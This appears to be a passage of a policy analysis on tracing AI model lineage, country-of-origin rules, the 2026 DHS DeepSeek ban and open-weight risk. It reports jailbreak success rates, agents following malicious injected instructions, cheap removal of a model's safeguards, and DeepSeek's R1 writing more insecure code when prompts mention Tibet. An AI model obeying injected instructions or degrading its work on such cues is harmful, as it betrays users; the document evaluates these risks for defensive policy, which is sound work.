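In Cisco's blog post on the study, Chang writes that the industry needn't wait for regulation to make such disclosure routine. But a developer with an embarrassing parent model has little reason to disclose it, and even an honest developer can't list training data that its supplier keeps secret. Fingerprints offer some check, but Cisco's kit needs downloadable weights, so a buyer can't use it on a closed model. Large buyers may have more influence if they refuse to sign a contract without a bill of materials.

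Stemler and Fordyce, who also work at Cisco, differ from Chang in emphasis. *Mitigating AI Supply Chain Risk Through Model Origin Visibility* describes tools that automatically flag models by geography or manufacturer and send them for review. They leave each organisation to decide whether geography matters. This is compatible with Chang's position as long as the flag leads to a review and not straight to a ban. Organisations still use the country-of-origin label because it takes almost no effort to check, while tracing lineage takes work. In the Techstrong TV interview, Chang said that organisations use the label to keep things easy for now.

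Better lineage evidence could also lead to broader restrictions. SecurityWeek's *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?* presented the study as a warning to companies that believe they have removed Chinese models, and those companies might respond by removing Nemotron as well. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, warns that a renamed model can carry the original's training with its origin undisclosed, and treats this as part of the danger from Chinese models. Chang's argument that labels fail to show Chinese ancestry doesn't by itself favour a lighter policy, because a government worried about inherited flaws could accept all of her evidence and extend its rules to dozens of American models.

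### An incomplete proxy or a poor one

According to the blog post, the study tested whether a model's publisher and country reliably predict its lineage, and found that they do not. This is correct, but NVIDIA's documentation had already established it eight months earlier, when Wang and colleagues named their Qwen base models. The fingerprints also show that the ancestry is still detectable after NVIDIA's further training, which matters most for models whose developers disclose less.

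The researchers chose Nemotron because some of its models have a documented Chinese parent, so the study can't show how common such parents are or how often country labels mislead. Cisco's launch post for the kit gives one other example, Composer 2, which the US coding company Cursor built partly on the Chinese model Kimi 2.5. These examples from two American companies show that the problem exists, but not that it is widespread.

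The researchers also did not measure security, including whether the Qwen-based Nemotron models share Qwen's weaknesses. Cisco already runs attack tests that could help answer this. It could run the same tests on Qwen3 14B and Nemotron-Cascade-14B-Thinking and see whether they fail on the same prompts. If their failures overlapped much more than those of two unrelated models, lineage would help a security team choose what to test. Otherwise, Chang's case for tracing lineage would be weaker, at least for jailbreaks.

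One documented exception is enough to support the paper's claim that the publisher's country may be an "incomplete proxy" for the risks a policy is meant to address. Chang made a stronger claim in the Techstrong TV interview, calling country of origin "a poor proxy for risk", although she added that it is "one piece of the puzzle". The stronger claim would need evidence that country of origin predicts risk badly across many models, which the Nemotron study did not test.

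Her own earlier results give the stronger claim only mixed support. In Cisco's 2025 test of eight open-weight models, multi-turn attacks succeeded on average 71 percent of the time against the three Chinese models and 52 percent against the four American ones. With so few models, the difference could easily be chance. Meta's Llama also did worse than all three Chinese models, so the country-of-origin label would have been a bad guide to choosing between them. Cisco could now run a much better test of how well the label predicts attack success by comparing the results on its leaderboard by developer's country.

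## US restrictions on Chinese models and the debate over open weights, July to December 2026

By the summer of 2026, US policymakers' attention had extended beyond DeepSeek's app to the Chinese models that American companies run themselves. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had opened a joint investigation in April. In July, according to *The AI Race Between Washington And Beijing Continues* (2026), policymakers were weighing how to limit exposure to Chinese models while businesses kept looking for cheaper tools. That month, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued an order against DeepSeek but did not publish it until October.

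### The federal ban on DeepSeek

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and to remove any they already had. He acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude a supplier from its systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the order's release date as 24 July, although Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) dates Mullin's letter to 26 June.

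Agencies could request an exception within 60 days of issuance. If that period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, according to *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an AI-written editorial in The Stochastic Parrot. That was almost four weeks before DHS made the order public. The agencies presumably received the order directly, but a supplier that first heard of it in October would have been too late to ask its agency customer to apply.

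Most of Mullin's reasons concern the service that DeepSeek runs. Its servers are in China, where the authorities have broad powers to access private companies' infrastructure. DeepSeek collects personal information from people who open accounts, and a government employee's prompts could give China useful intelligence. Mullin added that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". According to The Stochastic Parrot, the only research he cited for that claim was a study of DeepSeek's iPhone app, which can't show whether the weights are safe. He didn't cite either of the government's two earlier evaluations of DeepSeek's models, done through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

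The order does not cover national security systems. It also does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). But under the federal rules in the eCFR, such an order can also bind government contractors and subcontractors. When an earlier order under the same law banned products from the software company Acronis, contractors had to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they were supplying or using them, according to the National Law Review. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) adds that they had three business days to report anything they found.

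The day after the order became public, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security too far and politicising trade and technology, and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights. DeepSeek did not immediately comment, according to Chan (2026) in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*. Chan also reported that Beijing had proposed a week earlier to limit exports of certain advanced AI models, so both governments now treat some models as too sensitive to trade freely.

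### Whether the ban covers an NVIDIA model

Mullin also ordered agencies to remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls these products a major tracking challenge. The Stochastic Parrot found that the order does not define "implementations" or mention weights, so it is also hard to tell which products it covers. The following example tests this wording by applying Chang's argument about labels, but the example is not hers.

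A spreadsheet assistant that an agency buys from an American vendor could run on AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a small NVIDIA model for mathematics and code. NVIDIA says in its documentation that it made this model by further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek had made that model by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers generated by R1, so the assistant's weights would have originated with Alibaba.

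The ban probably covers the assistant. NVIDIA needed a working copy of DeepSeek's model to train it further, and "implementation" can naturally mean a working copy. The vendor's lawyer could argue that the word means a running DeepSeek system, such as a connection to DeepSeek's servers, and that the assistant contains none. Most of Mullin's reasons support the lawyer's reading, since nothing an employee types into the assistant reaches DeepSeek. But his warning about the models themselves supports the broader reading, because a flaw in DeepSeek's weights could have survived NVIDIA's training.

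Under the broader reading, the agency would have to remove an American model but could keep Alibaba's Qwen, because Mullin named only DeepSeek and its affiliates. It might also have to remove NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade-14B-Thinking, because a DeepSeek model generated some of the answers it was trained on.

To trace the assistant's origin, the agency would ask the vendor which model it runs and then look up that model's parent in NVIDIA's documentation. A model bill of materials would list both. Without one, the agency would need the weights, and even a fingerprint might not be enough. Cisco's kit relies on patterns that survive fine-tuning, so it should recognise a descendant of Qwen, but it might not identify DeepSeek's contribution, which was itself a round of fine-tuning. The agency would have to compare the assistant's weights with both Alibaba's original and DeepSeek's version to see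 which is closer. If the vendor keeps the weights on its own servers, the agency has to rely on what the vendor discloses.

DHS could settle much of this by stating whether "implementations" includes derived weights and, if so, how many generations back the ban goes.

### The House committees' report

The two House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook* on 20 November, after examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees presented the three companies as examples of a broader risk. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that any of them had broken the law.

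Airbnb uses customised Qwen models on US servers. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

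The committees accept that running these models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. That is close to Chang's point about operational control. The committees worry mainly about dependence, and they compare Chinese AI to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that American carriers bought. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The report's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted".

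The committees made five findings:

- Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the US economy, and much of that use is hard to track.
- Companies choose them for cost, customisation and performance, and no American open-weight model competes at the same price and quality.
- Much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply training data.
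- China deliberately spreads open-weight models to build global dependence, and has begun to make money from it.
- The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how they behave.

The recommendations fall under five headings, and none proposes banning private companies from using Chinese models. "Know What Is Running" is the closest to Chang's work and addresses the first finding. Spending records do little to show which models a company runs, because the weights are free. A list of brand names would miss the renamed models that the House Homeland Security Committee warns about, but an accurate bill of materials would catch them. People who want to ban Chinese models and people who want to keep using them could both support such an inventory, because listing a model doesn't require removing it.

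In August, before the investigation had finished, Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted Chinese industry experts who called the committees' request for documents from DoorDash politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and could be expected to quote critics of the request, but the warning about costs agrees with the committees' own second finding.

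### The case that origin matters

People who argue for judging a model by its country of origin usually cite Chinese law. Their argument is strongest for data on DeepSeek's own servers, but the state can also influence a model before its release. Chinese regulations require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the resulting political training can remain in the weights wherever someone runs them. Country of origin is therefore a fairly good proxy for political censorship.

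In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models did. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that led them away from the user's task. But three of the four American models were closed, so the security figures mostly compare open-weight Chinese models with closed American ones.

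In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned something politically sensitive in China. Without such a mention, 19 percent of R1's answers contained vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2 percent when the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. They ran the downloaded weights themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not explain the difference. CrowdStrike suggested that it might be a side effect of political training, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned it.

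The committees' fifth finding describes this sort of difference. A company that tested R1 on ordinary coding tasks would see only the 19 percent. Chang's advice to test a model for its intended use would help a Tibetan organisation more than a general benchmark would, but only if the testers mentioned Tibet. When tests can miss a problem, it is reasonable to give some weight to who trained the model and under what pressures.

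That reasoning supports a rule based on a model's lineage more than one based on its publisher's country. If political training can affect R1's code, it might also affect code from an American model built from DeepSeek's weights. Someone could test this by running CrowdStrike's prompts on AceReason-Nemotron-7B and on a similar model that wasn't built from a Chinese one.

Dependence on Chinese models is a separate concern that security tests can't address. The committees note that some Chinese licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. The comparison with Huawei is imperfect, because a developer can't switch off weights that a company has already downloaded.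 Still, a company that lost access to new versions would have a model that became more outdated each month. Customers of a closed American model are more exposed in one respect, because its developer can withdraw the model they are using now.

The committees' third finding makes it harder to say where a model comes from. In September the National Security Agency and two other US agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) from American models since late 2024, according to Bot Mutiny. Beijing has dismissed such accusations. If they are correct, some Chinese models draw heavily on American ones, and the entanglement that Chang describes runs in both directions. Such extraction may justify penalties for the companies, but it does not make their models more dangerous to use than others with the same abilities.

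### Test results by country

Cisco's 2025 study of eight open-weight models allows a rough comparison by country under the same test conditions. These are the shares of multi-turn attacks that succeeded:

| Country | Models | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek v3.1, GLM-4.5-Air | 48% to 86% | 71% |
| United States | Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4, GPT-OSS-20b, Gemma 3 1B | 26% to 87% | 52% |
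| France | Mistral Large 2 | 93% | 93% |

The 19-point gap between the Chinese and American averages could be due to chance. The seven results can be divided into a group of three and a group of four in 35 ways, and in seven of these the group of three has an average at least as high as the real Chinese group's. A random division would therefore give the group of three an average at least this bad one time in five.

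The models also differ in ways unrelated to nationality, such as size. Without Gemma, by far the smallest, the American average rises to 60 percent. The only French model did worst, but one model is not enough to conclude that French models are the most dangerous.

A buyer can compare the available models' results. A government writing a rule for hundreds of models it will never test has more reason to want an average by country, but calculating one would require many more models than this, matched for size and release date.

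### Where Chang stands on open weights

Chang accepts country-based rules that sanction a company or favour domestic suppliers, but not ones that judge a model's security by its country of origin. Her studies do not settle how much risk a government should tolerate when testing cannot rule out a hidden flaw, and much of her disagreement with the House committees may depend on that question.

The committees' chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, also want a national effort to develop American models that companies can download and adapt. Chang views investment in open-weight models favourably, but her Nemotron study makes it harder to say what would count as an American alternative. If an American company builds a model on Qwen, customers get an American supplier, but the company may want to build on Alibaba's next model too, so some of the dependence remains. A programme to fund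 American models should therefore specify whether the money is for the final training alone or for all of the model's development, including the base model.

Other critics worry about releasing any powerful weights, whatever the developer's nationality. Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some models may be too dangerous to release openly, partly because a developer cannot take the weights back. The House committees cite a September 2026 case in which an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's American developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, and the committees say that a few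 thousand dollars of computing is enough to remove its safeguards.

Chang shares part of this concern, since she and her colleagues ask developers to make safety behaviour harder to remove. But most of her advice is for companies that deploy models, and it does little against someone who downloads one to attack others. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model. Testing the banks' own models, adding guardrails to them or banning DeepSeek in their offices would not have affected the attacker's copy.

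Defenders of openness ask how much danger a release adds to what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), but found too little evidence to judge the added risk for most kinds of misuse. They also credited open models with wider access, easier research and less concentration of power. Zhipu's model makes the added risk in cybersecurity harder to dismiss than it was in 2024. Chang's support for open weights is more practical. She assumes companies will use them and says they should learn to do so safely. Her studies do not set a threshold above which a developer should keep a model closed.

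Cisco has a stake in that question because it publishes open-weight models. It built Foundation-Sec-8B, a cybersecurity model, from Meta's Llama 3.1, and later released a version trained to follow instructions. The Llama 3.1 family did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's first jailbreak test, so Cisco chose a starting point with a known weakness. Foundation-Sec is much less worrying than Zhipu's newest model because it has only eight billion parameters. But a model that helps defenders understand an attack can also help an attacker, and Cisco cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.
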